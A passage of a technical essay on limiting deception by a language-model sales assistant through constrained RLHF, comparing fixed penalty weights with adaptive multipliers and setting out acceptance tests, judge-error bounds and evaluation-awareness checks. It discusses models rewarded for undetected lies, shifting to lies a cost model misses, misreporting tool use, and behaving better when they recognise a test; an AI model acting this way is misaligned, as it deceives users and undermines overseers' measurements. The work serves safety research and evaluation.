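The reward for deception can also change after the designer has chosen the weight, for example because the model finds a more persuasive lie. If g rises to 1.5, a fixed weight of 1.25 no longer exceeds the gain, and the model deceives in 75% of its answers. Under the constraint, λ rises to 1.75 and the rate returns to 2%. If g instead falls to 0.5, the fixed weight reduces deception to about 0.01%, while under the constraint λ falls to 0.75 and the rate stays at 2%.

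Errors in the cost model change the comparison. With a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.9 and a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.05, a 2% budget calls for a threshold of 6.7% or a fixed weight of 1.47. The table shows what happens if the designer leaves both settings alone:

| What changes | Deception rate with a fixed weight | Deception rate with a constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | 2% |
| TPR falls to 0.5 | 88% | 3.8% |
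| FPR falls to 0.01 | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| TPR falls to 0.5 and FPR to 0.01 | 80% | 11.6% |
| FPR rises to 0.08 | 3.1% | No model can meet the threshold |

*Illustrative arithmetic from the two-answer example, with random cost-model errors.*

When the TPR falls to 0.5, the fixed weight penalizes a deceptive answer by an average of only 0.66 more than an honest one, which is less than the gain of 1. Under the constraint, the extra flagged answers raise λ to 2.63. Deception still exceeds the budget, but by much less than with the fixed weight.

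A rise in the FPR causes more problems for the constraint than for the fixed weight. At 8%, the FPR exceeds the threshold, so λ keeps climbing, with the effects on honest pitches described earlier. Under the fixed weight, deception rises slightly, to 3.1%, with no additional pressure on honest answers.

The constraint is therefore more robust to a stronger temptation to deceive or a cost model that misses more lies, while the fixed weight is more robust to changes in false alarms. Training tends to reward undetected lies, which favours the constraint. But neither helps if the model can switch to lies that the cost model always misses. Both lead to 99.8% deception in the earlier version of the example that includes such lies.

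These rates also apply only once training has settled. A constrained run that is still oscillating could end at a worse rate than a fixed weight would have given.

### Safe RLHF against seven fixed weights

Dai and colleagues compared their adaptive multiplier with fixed penalty weights on harmful content. For the fixed weights, they used what they call reward shaping, training models on the reward r − νC with ν set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. They then used GPT-4 to compare each model's answers with Alpaca-7B's, separately for helpfulness and harmlessness.

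Weights of 0.01 and 0.5 improved helpfulness but reduced harmlessness, and weights of 5 or more did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but improved the model less than *Safe RLHF* did. Dai and colleagues attribute *Safe RLHF*'s advantage to its multiplier, which fell once the model met the limit and so did not push the model too far towards harmlessness.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out that some fixed weight could have matched the constraint. If the duality gap is zero, a fixed weight equal to the multiplier's final value should lead to the same ideal model. The seven weights tested were far apart, with none between 2 and 5 and none set to that final value. The formula for the fixed weights also lacks *Safe RLHF*'s division by 1 + λ, so at a weight of 100 the cost would have overwhelmed the KL term and the loss on example answers. Some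 of the difference in results may come from the missing division rather than from adapting the weight.

GPT-4's comparisons also can't show which method better keeps harm below a stated limit. A designer with a deception budget would need to know how far each model's harm rate was from its target and how much that gap varied between runs.

Du and colleagues combined the two approaches in the harm experiment described earlier. They first trained with a fixed weight of 2, then updated the multiplier for 20 steps. They also tried different thresholds, and looser ones made the model more helpful but less harmless. They chose a threshold of 1.495 because it gave a good balance.

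A designer who tunes a threshold in this way uses it much like a penalty weight. The constraint still controls the cost more directly, but the threshold no longer expresses a requirement that existed before training. A deception budget has the same weakness if the designer raises it whenever sales look disappointing.

### The case for constraints

Ramirez and colleagues argue that fixed weights are the wrong default for requirements that designers cannot negotiate. Besides the concern that a weight hides how much of the requirement a designer has given up, they object that some constrained problems have no suitable weight, and that a suitable weight may take a lot of time and computation to find. Their tests use a mathematical example and small classifiers.

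The mathematical example is:

minimise cos x, subject to sin x ≤ ε, for x between 0 and π/2

Consider minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε, where ε is strictly between 0 and 1. Since cos x falls as x increases, the best choice is the largest x that the limit allows, which is arcsin ε. The version with a fixed weight c minimises cos x + c·sin x instead. This function is concave, so its lowest point is always at one end of the range. A weight below 1 gives x = π/2, which breaks the limit, while a weight above 1 gives x = 0, which stays further inside the limit than necessary. No fixed weight gives x = arcsin ε, even if it equals the correct Lagrange multiplier for the constrained problem.

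An adaptive multiplier alone did not solve the problem either. With plain dual ascent, x oscillated or stopped at an end of its range. With a proportional-integral controller, training reached the right answer at all eight limits tested. The controller works here because it is equivalent to adding a squared penalty on violations, which makes the right answer a local minimum. The example therefore supports damped constrained training, but a designer cannot assume that plain dual ascent has the same advantage.

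This objection also seems less troubling for deception than for problems that need a single fixed solution, because a language model samples its answers and can mix two behaviours. If a system chooses π/2 with probability ε and 0 otherwise, its average sine is ε and its average cosine is 1 − ε. At ε = 0.1, the average cosine is 0.9, which is lower and therefore better than the 0.995 from the best single choice. A weight of 1 makes this mixture optimal, but it makes other mixtures of the two choices equally good. In language-model training, the KL term can single out one mixture. The objection remains relevant because a real network may not learn the right mixture on every prompt.

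The second objection, about the cost of tuning, seems stronger. Ramirez and colleagues trained a digit classifier that had to keep at most 50% of its connections. They searched for a weight that came within one percentage point of this limit:

| Run | Penalty weight | Connections kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3% |
| 3 | 0.032 | 68.1% |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% |
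| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% |

*Results from Ramirez and colleagues, for a digit classifier.*

The paper cites earlier work in which a constrained method solved the same problem in one run, and in its own timing test, constrained training took only 1.6% longer per run. It also says that overshooting the limit harms performance, but this test offers little evidence of that, since the network with 25.3% of its connections was 99.97% accurate on the training data, compared with 99.99% for the final one.

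Finding a fixed weight that meets a deception budget may take fewer than seven runs, because the earlier formula for the correct multiplier can give the next weight to try from one measured deception rate. A constraint could still save a lot of compute. A full training cycle for the 7-billion-parameter models of Pandit and colleagues took 232 to 240 GPU hours, so seven would take more than 1,600.

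In the classification test, a linear model had to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. Ramirez and colleagues tried the same 20 values, from 0 to 100, as fixed weights and as step sizes for a multiplier. None of the fixed weights came within one percentage point of the target. The 14 smallest left the average between 50% and 54%, and the other six raised it to 75% or more. With a multiplier, 15 of the 20 step sizes reached the target with 84% accuracy, compared with 74% accuracy for the fixed weight that came closest to the target.

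The failed step sizes were all too small for the multiplier to reach the right value in time. The successful ones ended with a multiplier of about 1.83 (1.86 in one case), which falls between two of the fixed weights on the list, 1 and 2.15. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might find a suitable weight in that gap. The test therefore shows that a step size is much easier to guess than a weight. A practical shortcut may be to run the constraint once and use its final multiplier as the first fixed weight to try.

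Critics of constraints argue that fixed weights are simple and often work well enough. Proponents of constraints reply that a Lagrangian method uses most of the same training code, and that an acceptable trade-off is not the same as meeting a requirement. They accept that constrained problems can be noisy and hard to solve, and that meeting a limit in training doesn't guarantee meeting it on new data, but they point out that fixed weights have the same problems with noise and new data.

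A constraint adjusts the penalty weight automatically when the data changes, but it makes training somewhat less stable. Noisy measurements of deception affect only the model's updates when the weight is fixed, whereas under a constraint they also change the weight, and changes in the model and the weight then affect each other.

### Penalising only the excess

Pandit and colleagues argue for a fixed weight, but they apply it only to the amount by which the average cost exceeds the threshold:

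maximise E[r] − λ·max(E[c] − d, 0)

A rectified penalty adds the cost to the update, with weight λ, only when a batch's average cost exceeds the budget d. Training also adds a KL term. Because the penalty applies to the batch average rather than to each answer, as in RePO, it can enforce a positive deception budget.

Suppose every reward lies between −R and R, and the designer tolerates an excess of δ above the threshold. According to their theorem, if λ is at least R/δ, the best possible model for this objective exceeds the threshold by at most δ and earns at least as much reward as the best model within the threshold.

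The claim about reward follows because a model within the threshold incurs no penalty and is always available as an alternative. The limit on the excess follows by contradiction. If the best model exceeded the threshold by more than δ, it would lose more than R in penalties, so its total score would be below zero. A model within the threshold would then score higher, provided that its average reward is not negative.

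The theorem doesn't state that last condition, although it allows negative rewards. Doubling the required weight to 2R/δ repairs the proof. The theorem also leaves out the KL term and assumes an exact optimum and a cost model that scores answers correctly. "Certifiable" in the paper's title therefore applies to an idealised problem, not to the behaviour of a trained model.

The guarantee is also loose at practical weights. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the budget is 2%, a weight of 20 guarantees a deception rate of at most 7%. Guaranteeing 2.1% would take a weight of 1,000.

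In the two-answer example, a rectified penalty with any weight of at least 1.25 leads to exactly 2% deception. There is no penalty until deception exceeds 2%, and then the penalty outweighs the gain from further deception. The designer therefore only needs to set the weight high enough. If g rises to 1.5, a weight of 20 still gives 2%, whereas an ordinary fixed weight of 1.25 would give 75%.

The weight needed to match the constraint depends on the penalty's shape. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, explains that smooth penalties, such as squared ones, typically match the constraint only as their weight grows without limit. In the example, a penalty of 60 times the squared excess would still leave deception at about 3%. Some penalties with a sharp corner, like the one in max(·, 0), can match the constraint at a finite weight if further conditions hold. But *CSPO* also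 warns that large weights can make updates noisier and the model too cautious.

Small batches would make this caution worse for a deception budget. At a true rate of 2%, about 47% of batches of 128 answers exceed the limit by chance because they contain three or more deceptive answers. A penalty with a weight of 20 would apply to each of these batches, even though the model is within its budget. The average weight would be about 9, compared with the 1.25 needed in the example, so training would probably push deception below 2%. It might also make honest pitches vaguer if the cost model wrongly flags them as deceptive.

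### What the tests of rectified penalties show

Pandit and colleagues separated the effect of their penalty from that of their new cost model by training all four combinations. People judged the answers to prompts from the researchers' own dataset and from JailbreakBench, an outside set of 200 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers:

| Cost model | Training objective | Safe, own prompts | Safe, JailbreakBench | Safe and helpful, JailbreakBench |
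|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adaptive multiplier | 64.0% | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Rectified penalty | 70.3% | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| New | Adaptive multiplier | 75.3% | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| New | Rectified penalty | 93.6% | 91.5% | 85.5% |

*Results from Pandit and colleagues, for harmful content.*

The rectified penalty did better with either cost model. The share of answers that were both safe and helpful also rose, so the gain did not come merely from refusing more often. On both sets of prompts, replacing the cost model helped somewhat more than replacing the objective.

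It is less clear that the rectified form was responsible. The fixed weight was 20, so if the adaptive runs kept *Safe RLHF*'s starting multiplier of 0.5 or 1, they may have spent much of training with a far weaker penalty. The new cost model also outputs a probability between 0 and 1, which changes a multiplier more slowly than scores that vary by 20 points. Comparing the fixed penalty with a multiplier tuned for this scale would have been fairer.

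The published thresholds are −0.4 and −0.5, but an average probability can't be negative. If training used these thresholds as printed, the penalty never switched off and the method was equivalent to a fixed penalty weight of 20. The numbers would make sense if training used the cost model's raw score instead of its probability, or if the minus sign follows the reversed notation in *Safe RLHF*. Anyone reproducing the method should first find out which thresholds training used and what they applied to, because this determines whether the experiment tested a rectified penalty.

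The choice of weight still mattered. With weights between 3 and 10, many answers to adversarial prompts remained unsafe. A weight of 30 moved every answer to the safe side but reduced the reward for many of them, including harmless ones. Pandit and colleagues accept that the right weight depends on the task and call for methods that adapt it without losing stability.

In JailbreakBench's fraud and deception category, the *Safe RLHF* model gave unsafe answers to 11 of the 20 prompts, and the new model to 2. These prompts test whether a model helps someone else deceive, so a model could refuse all of them and still lie to its own users, for example about a pair of headphones.

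### How far the two arguments conflict

Ramirez and colleagues argue for constraints over fixed penalties, and Pandit and colleagues propose a fixed penalty, but the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Ramirez and colleagues criticize ordinary weighted sums, which penalize every unit of cost. They explicitly exempt penalties on violations, which they consider a principled way to solve constrained problems. Pandit and colleagues' objective falls under this exemption because it includes a stated threshold.

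A short identity makes the connection closer. If Λ is the highest value that a multiplier may take, then:

Λ·max(E[c] − d, 0) = the largest value of λ(E[c] − d) for λ between 0 and Λ

A rectified penalty with weight Λ defines the same optimization problem as a constraint whose multiplier is capped at Λ. The run script for *Safe RLHF* caps the multiplier at 5, so it is also solving the problem with a rectified penalty of weight 5.

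The rectified penalty applies its full weight as soon as a batch exceeds the threshold and drops to zero when a batch falls below it. A multiplier changes gradually and can settle at an intermediate value such as 1.25. The rectified penalty responds faster and has no accumulated error to undo, but a multiplier can average out some of the noise in small batches. This averaging seems a good reason to prefer a multiplier with a cap when the deception budget is small.

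Both approaches still rely on the flagged rate. If the false positive rate rises above the threshold, a rectified penalty stays on permanently and a capped multiplier rises to its cap. In both cases, though, the penalty for a flagged honest answer has an upper limit.

### When a price beats a limit

Economists have long compared prices with limits. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) considers a planner who wants a producer to supply the right amount of something, such as clean air. The planner can order a quantity, or set a price and let the producer decide how much to supply. If the planner knows all the costs and benefits, and the problem has the usual convex shape, the two methods give the same result. Without convexity, there may be no price that leads to the desired quantity, as in the cosine example.

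The methods differ when the planner is uncertain about costs. An order fixes the quantity even if it proves unexpectedly expensive. A price lets the producer supply less in that case, but leaves the planner unsure how much they will get. According to Bourany (2023), in *Price vs Quantity*, an error of α in the estimated marginal cost changes the quantity by α/C″, where C″ is the slope of the marginal cost curve. Substituting this into the planner's total benefit gives the expected advantage of a price:

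σ²(B″ + C″)/(2C″²)

σ² is the variance of the error, and B″ is the negative slope of the marginal benefit curve. (The slides omit the square in the denominator.) A price is better when the marginal benefit curve is flatter than the marginal cost curve, and a limit is better when it is steeper. In *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, Weitzman (2019) finds that the same rule holds for separate jurisdictions that affect one another's pollution, if their uncertainties are independent.

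For a deception budget, the commodity is honesty, its cost is the reward the model gives up, and its benefit is the harm avoided. At a 2% budget, the marginal cost of honesty in the two-answer example changes by β/(ε(1 − ε)), or about 5.1, per unit of deception rate, which is 0.051 per percentage point. If one unit of reward is worth $20 of profit, the rule favours a limit when each additional percentage point of deception raises the harm from the next lie by more than about $1.

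If every misled customer returns the headphones and costs the company $25, the hundredth lie does as much harm as the first, and a fixed weight equal to that harm is reasonable by this reasoning. The harm per lie can also rise steeply, for example if customers stop believing honest pitches after hearing of enough false ones, or if a regulator suspends sales above a certain rate of deception. Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Too few would be disastrous and extra ones would be useless, so it is better to order the flights than to offer a price and wait to see how many planes arrive.

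The rule is a limited guide to deception. It is an approximation for small errors, but an increase of 0.5 in g moves the fixed-weight model from 2% to 75% deception. If every lie does 1.25 units of harm, the argument for a fixed weight even justifies this outcome, because each lie now gains 1.5. A designer who requires honesty will reject that conclusion whatever the slopes are.

Weitzman also notes that the choice stops mattering if planners can adjust their instruments continually and producers respond at once. Training comes fairly close to this, because the designer can measure flagged answers after every batch and change the penalty. The multiplier does this, which removes most of the uncertainty about g but not about the cost model's errors, because every adjustment depends on what the cost model flags.

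His claim that a planner needs the same information to set the right price as to set the right quantity holds here when the designer chooses a budget by balancing reward against harm, but not when the budget comes from the number of misled customers that the company can trace and refund. In that case, the designer can set the budget without knowing g, but would need to know g to choose a fixed weight that achieves the same rate.

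### A decision rule

For a positive deception budget, a constraint with a capped multiplier seems the best default. The reward for deception is hard to know in advance and likely to change as the model learns, and a fixed weight fails worst under those conditions. The rule below gives the exceptions. It rests on the arithmetic above and on experiments with harm and classifiers, so a designer should test it on dishonesty before relying on it.

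1. **If nobody can defend a particular deception rate, use a fixed weight.** Set it from the estimated harm of a lie, try values on either side, and publish the rate that results.
2. **If the training threshold is exactly zero, use a fixed weight.** With a multiplier, the designer would end up choosing the final weight through a cap or a stopping time anyway.
3. **If the false positive rate might reach the threshold before the next check, hold the weight fixed for now.** Measure the cost model's errors again, correct the threshold, and only then let the multiplier move.
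4. **In other cases, use a constraint and cap the multiplier above the value that training is likely to need.** In the example with an imperfect cost model, a cap of 3 covers both the starting value of 1.47 and the 2.63 needed after the TPR falls to 0.5.
5. **If the multiplier still will not settle, freeze it near its recent average and continue training.** Have people measure the resulting deception rate, and repeat the measurement whenever the reward model, cost model, prompts or KL reference model changes.

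## Testing the trained model against the budget

A training log shows how often the cost model flagged answers, which can differ from how often the finished model deceives. In the earlier example, the true deception rate could be 11.6% when the flagged rate was 6.7%, because training had changed the cost model's error rates. The log also averages over many checkpoints and covers training prompts rather than customers' questions.

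In *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents*, Si, Jang and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to choose between a cheap and an expensive language model while limiting how often the system could miss the right answer. Their training guarantee assumed that the network converged, so they recalibrated the final version on held-out data. They studied reliability, not deception, but a deception budget needs a similar check after training.

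### An acceptance test

The designer could test the model as follows:

1. Freeze one checkpoint, together with the system prompt and sampling settings that customers will get.
2. Write down the budget, the number of answers, the pass mark and the treatment of "unclear" labels before generating anything.
3. Draw fresh prompts from each domain and level of stakes, and generate one answer to each. If the model lies consistently on some prompts, ten answers to each of 60 prompts give much less information than 600 answers to different prompts.
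4. Label the answers with a judge that played no part in training, and have people review them alongside the model's replies to neutral questions.
5. Calculate a 95% upper confidence bound on the deception rate, and accept the model only if the bound is below the budget.

The upper bound is the highest true deception rate that would produce so few deceptive answers at least 5% of the time. A model with a 2% deception rate would produce 150 honest answers in a row with probability 0.98¹⁵⁰, or 4.8%. Finding no deception in 150 answers therefore supports a 2% limit.

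Each deceptive answer in the sample raises the number required:

| Deceptive answers found | Answers needed for a 2% budget | Answers needed for a 0.1% budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 240 | 4,800 |
| 2 | 320 | 6,300 |
| 6 | 590 | 11,900 |

*Calculated from the binomial distribution and rounded up, assuming independent answers and correct labels.*

At an observed rate of 1%, about 600 answers are enough for a 2% budget, because six deceptive answers in 600 give an upper bound of 1.96%. Five in 500 is the same rate but gives a bound of 2.1%, which is over the budget. A budget of 0.1% needs about twenty times as many answers if the observed rate is again half the budget.

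A model that meets the budget can also fail the test by bad luck. If its true deception rate is 1%, it has a 22% chance of producing 150 honest answers in a row, and about a 61% chance of producing at most six deceptive answers in 600. Raising its chance of passing to 90% takes about 1,270 answers, with at most 17 deceptive ones allowed.

A model that deceives at exactly the budgeted rate of 2% will fail the test about 95% of the time. The designer should therefore train for a rate below the budget, such as 1%. With the earlier cost model (TPR 0.9, FPR 0.05), this lowers the training threshold from 6.7% to 5.85%.

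Each group of questions with its own limit needs its own sample. If the sales assistant's limit is 2% for questions about comfort and 0.1% for questions about hearing safety, the second group alone needs about 3,000 answers. Requiring every group to pass doesn't mean the confidence level needs to be stricter, because a model that exceeds one group's limit still has at most a 5% chance of passing that group's test. But with more groups, a model that is within every limit has more chances to fail.

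### How judge error widens the bound

These sample sizes assume correct labels. An automatic judge can label far more answers than people can, but its errors add uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct the flagged rate with the same formula as the threshold correction and calculate how uncertain the result is. Leaving out their small-sample adjustments, the standard error of the corrected deception rate p is:

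√[ f(1 − f)/n + p²·TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − p)²·FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ ] / (TPR − FPR)

Here f is the share of n answers that the judge flags. People labelled m₁ deceptive answers and m₀ honest answers to measure the judge's errors.

Suppose a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05 flags 5.85% of 10,000 answers, which gives a corrected deception rate of 1%. If people measured the judge's error rates on 100 deceptive and 1,000 honest answers, the upper bound is about 2.4% and the model fails. With a perfect judge, the bound would be 1.2%. Most of the extra width comes from uncertainty about the FPR, and getting the bound below 2% would take about 2,200 labelled honest answers. People could instead settle whether the model passes by labelling about 600 of its answers directly.

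Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, derive a condition for when a judge beats human labels alone. By their formula, a judge with a TPR of 0.9 needs an FPR below about 0.45% when the budget is 2% and the true rate is 1%. None of the three settings of Cundy and Gleave's lie detector described earlier would qualify. Accurate judges helped considerably in their experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and harmful answers in *Noisy but Valid*. But the paper's simulated example used a failure limit of 25%, and the researchers warn that their approximations may be less precise for rare failures.

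The judge's error rates must also be measured on outputs from the model under test. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had one judge mark two models' answers to biology questions. The judge's TPR − FPR was 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for the other. In one subject, using the same error rates for both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion that the better model was worse. This experiment measured correctness, not deception.

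Fiedler finds that prediction-powered inference is more robust. The method takes the deception rate in a random, human-labelled sample and adjusts it for any difference between the rates at which the judge flags responses in that sample and in the full set. The gain would be small here, because by the usual variance formula, a judge with a 5% FPR would reduce the variance by at most 13% at a true deception rate of 1%, compared with about 80% for a judge with a 0.1% FPR.

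If a judge finds no deception, that is not evidence that the deception rate is low. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge of customer-transaction agents reported no defects in a batch where people confirmed 23. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a way to send uncertain cases to people while limiting the error rate among the judge's remaining verdicts. That limit is not enough when deception is rare. If 1% of answers are deceptive, a judge that calls every answer honest misses all the deception but has an error rate of only 1%.

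For a small deception budget, whether the model passes should therefore depend on a random sample labelled by people. The judge is more useful for finding lies to study. At a 1% deception rate, it would flag about 585 of 10,000 answers, and reviewers would find about 90 deceptive ones among them, compared with about six in a random sample of 600.

### Prompts that resemble real use

The confidence bound accounts only for random sampling error, not for a test set that differs from what customers ask or a model that behaves better when it detects a test.

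OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a test that addresses both problems. OpenAI takes recent conversations with an older model, removes a reply and has the new model write a replacement. The analysis covered about 1.3 million conversations. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real ones and almost all of the traditional test prompts.

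Williams, Sheahan and colleagues predicted the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including deceiving users about tool use, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They fixed the graders before measuring the rates, then used the same graders after release. The predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.5. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a form of dishonesty in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a search. The actual rate was 35.2 cases per 100,000 turns, about 21 times the forecast of 1.7, mainly because the simulated environment differed from the real one.

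A sales assistant that has never been released has no past conversations to replay, so the company could start with a small supervised pilot. Outside reviewers usually lack access to private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines public conversations as a substitute. OpenAI reports an average error factor of 2.44 with public conversations, against 1.75 with its own recent data. Representative conversations also contain few high-stakes questions, so the designer still has to add prompts for those groups and weight each group by its share of real use when calculating the overall rate.

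Checking whether the model mentions being tested is not enough to establish whether it recognises the test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 recognised evaluations 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, while spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that linear probes could distinguish evaluation prompts from deployment prompts in all six models it examined, so a model may represent the difference without mentioning it.

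Training a model against deception may make it more likely to recognise tests. Apollo Research found that after training against scheming, explicit reasoning about being evaluated rose from 0.9% to 5.5% of samples for o4-mini and from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3. Some of the measured improvement in behaviour could therefore come from the model recognising the test. A designer can compare deception rates between prompts the model classifies as tests and prompts it doesn't, though a difference could also arise because the two groups contain different kinds of question.

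### High-confidence Safe RLHF

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adds a final test to constrained training. Its method, HC-RLHF, limits harmful content rather than deception. It uses one set of prompts to train a candidate model and a separate set to test it. If the candidate fails, the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of the model.

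During training, HC-RLHF uses a deliberately pessimistic constraint:

average cost + K·(standard deviation of cost) ≤ d

The extra term leaves a margin for the final test and for the risk that repeated optimisation on the same prompts makes the candidate look safer than it is. Its size is:

K = 4·t/√B + 2·t/√n

B is the batch size, n is the number of test prompts, and t is a value from Student's t-distribution, about 1.28 for large samples at 90% confidence. The researchers chose the factors 4 and 2 by experiment. A multiplier enforces the constraint in the usual way.

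For the final test, the cost model scores the candidate's answers to the reserved prompts. The candidate passes if the average score plus t·s/√n is no higher than the threshold, where s is the standard deviation of the scores. (The printed algorithm omits the threshold at this step, which makes no difference only when the threshold is zero.)

The method provably has at most a 10% chance of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds the threshold, if the sample average is normally distributed and the prompts do not change after training. This guarantee applies to the procedure, not to each model that passes. If every candidate exceeded the threshold, up to 10% could still pass, and every model that passed would be unsafe.

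The guarantee also applies only to the learned cost, which can differ from actual harm. The same cost model guides training and scores the final test, so harmful answers that it misses in training can also pass the test. This is a serious weakness, since Pandit and colleagues found that two cost models disagreed about most of the answers they both scored. HC-RLHF's cost model is also trained only on rankings, so a threshold of zero doesn't correspond to a fixed level of harm.

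The researchers ran the whole procedure 30 times with Qwen2-1.5B and a threshold of zero. Every candidate passed the test and met the limit on a large held-out set. No failures in 30 runs gives a 95% upper bound of 9.5% on the failure rate, just low enough to support the promised 10%. But since no candidate failed, these runs didn't show whether the test can reject a bad model.

In another experiment, Llama-3.2-3B was trained on 72,000 prompts, with 4,000 more reserved for the test. Both HC-RLHF and *Safe RLHF* met thresholds of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12. Each result comes from a single run. On 100 other prompts, a GPT judge preferred HC-RLHF's answer for harmlessness in 46 cases and *Safe RLHF*'s in 29. For helpfulness, it preferred HC-RLHF's in 55 cases and *Safe RLHF*'s in 30. HC-RLHF also replaces PPO with a simpler reinforcement-learning algorithm, so the pessimistic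 constraint may not explain all of the improvement.

*High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback* (Tse, Thomas and Niekum, 2025) uses a similar final test to guarantee a model's performance. Neither method seems to have been tried on dishonesty.

### Adapting the method to deception

The most important change would be to replace the cost model with human labels in the final test. The bound would then apply to the deception rate itself, subject to labelling errors.

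The t-test would also need to be replaced. If all 150 labels are "honest", their standard deviation is zero, so the t-test gives an upper bound of 0%, while the exact binomial bound is 2%. HC-RLHF's appendix offers Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative, which is valid for costs of 0 or 1 but very cautious. To support a 2% budget at 95% confidence, it would require about 3,750 answers without any deception, compared with 150 for the exact binomial bound.

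The published margin would be too strict for a small budget. With a cost of 0 or 1, 4,000 test prompts and batches of 128 answers, K is about 0.5. For a threshold of 2%, the constraint then forces the flagged rate down to about 0.14%, even with a perfect cost model, which could make the assistant evasive. Choosing the training target from the planned test, as in the earlier example of training for 1%, avoids this.

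### After a failed test

The right response depends on why the model failed:

| What the test shows | What to do |
|---|---|
| The measured rate is below the budget but the bound is above it | Plan a larger test on fresh prompts, or train for a lower rate |
| The measured rate is too high, but the cost model's error rates have not changed | Lower the threshold and continue training |
| People find many lies that the cost model missed | Relabel recent answers, retrain the cost model, then retrain the language model |
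| Labellers disagree about what counts as deception | Clarify the definition and relabel the training data |
| Deception is concentrated in one group | Give that group its own budget |
| Retrained models keep failing | Withhold the model |

*Suggested responses, not published results.*

Lowering the threshold requires no new labels, but it mostly penalizes honest answers if the model has learned lies that the cost model misses.

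When a developer withholds a model, its replacement may still be unsafe. Chittepu and colleagues count "No Solution Found" as a safe outcome and suggest that a developer might return to the base model. In the two-answer example, the starting model deceives 20% of the time, so the fallback has to pass the same test.

Testing checkpoints until one passes makes it more likely that a checkpoint passes by chance. If ten checkpoints all have a true deception rate of 2%, and each has about a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Adding answers to a failed test until the bound drops below the budget also makes a chance pass more likely.

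It is better to choose a checkpoint on separate development prompts and test it once. Feng and colleagues also recommend choosing the judge on separate data. A designer who plans ten tests can allow each a 0.5% chance of passing a bad model instead of 5%, which keeps the total at or below 5%. With a 2% budget, a test with no deceptive answers then needs a sample of 263. If the number of attempts is unknown, the designer can allow 2.5% for the first test, 1.25% for the second, and half the previous allowance for each later test. Each attempt needs new prompts because retraining on the failures makes the old prompts easier.

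### What a reviewer should ask to see

An outside reviewer can check most of this without access to the training code. They should ask for:

- the deception budget, the definition of deception behind it, and the date on which the developer set it. A budget raised after a failed test needs an explanation.
- the training threshold and its calculation. If it equals the budget, the developer probably made no correction for cost-model errors.
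- the true and false positive rates of the cost model and the test judge, with the number of labels and the model version behind each. A judge that caught all of 20 known lies could still have a TPR of only 86%, and *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) warns against treating such an estimate as certain.
- the full history of the multiplier, including any cap or reset. The final value alone would not show an oscillation.
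- deception rates by group, with the number of answers and the upper bound for each.
- a record of every acceptance test, including failures and abandoned tests.
- the test prompts, and the share that the model classifies as tests when asked, compared with the same figure for real conversations.
- a random sample of the labelled answers, to label independently. With six deceptive answers in 600, changing one honest label to deceptive raises the upper bound from 1.96% to about 2.2%, and the model fails.
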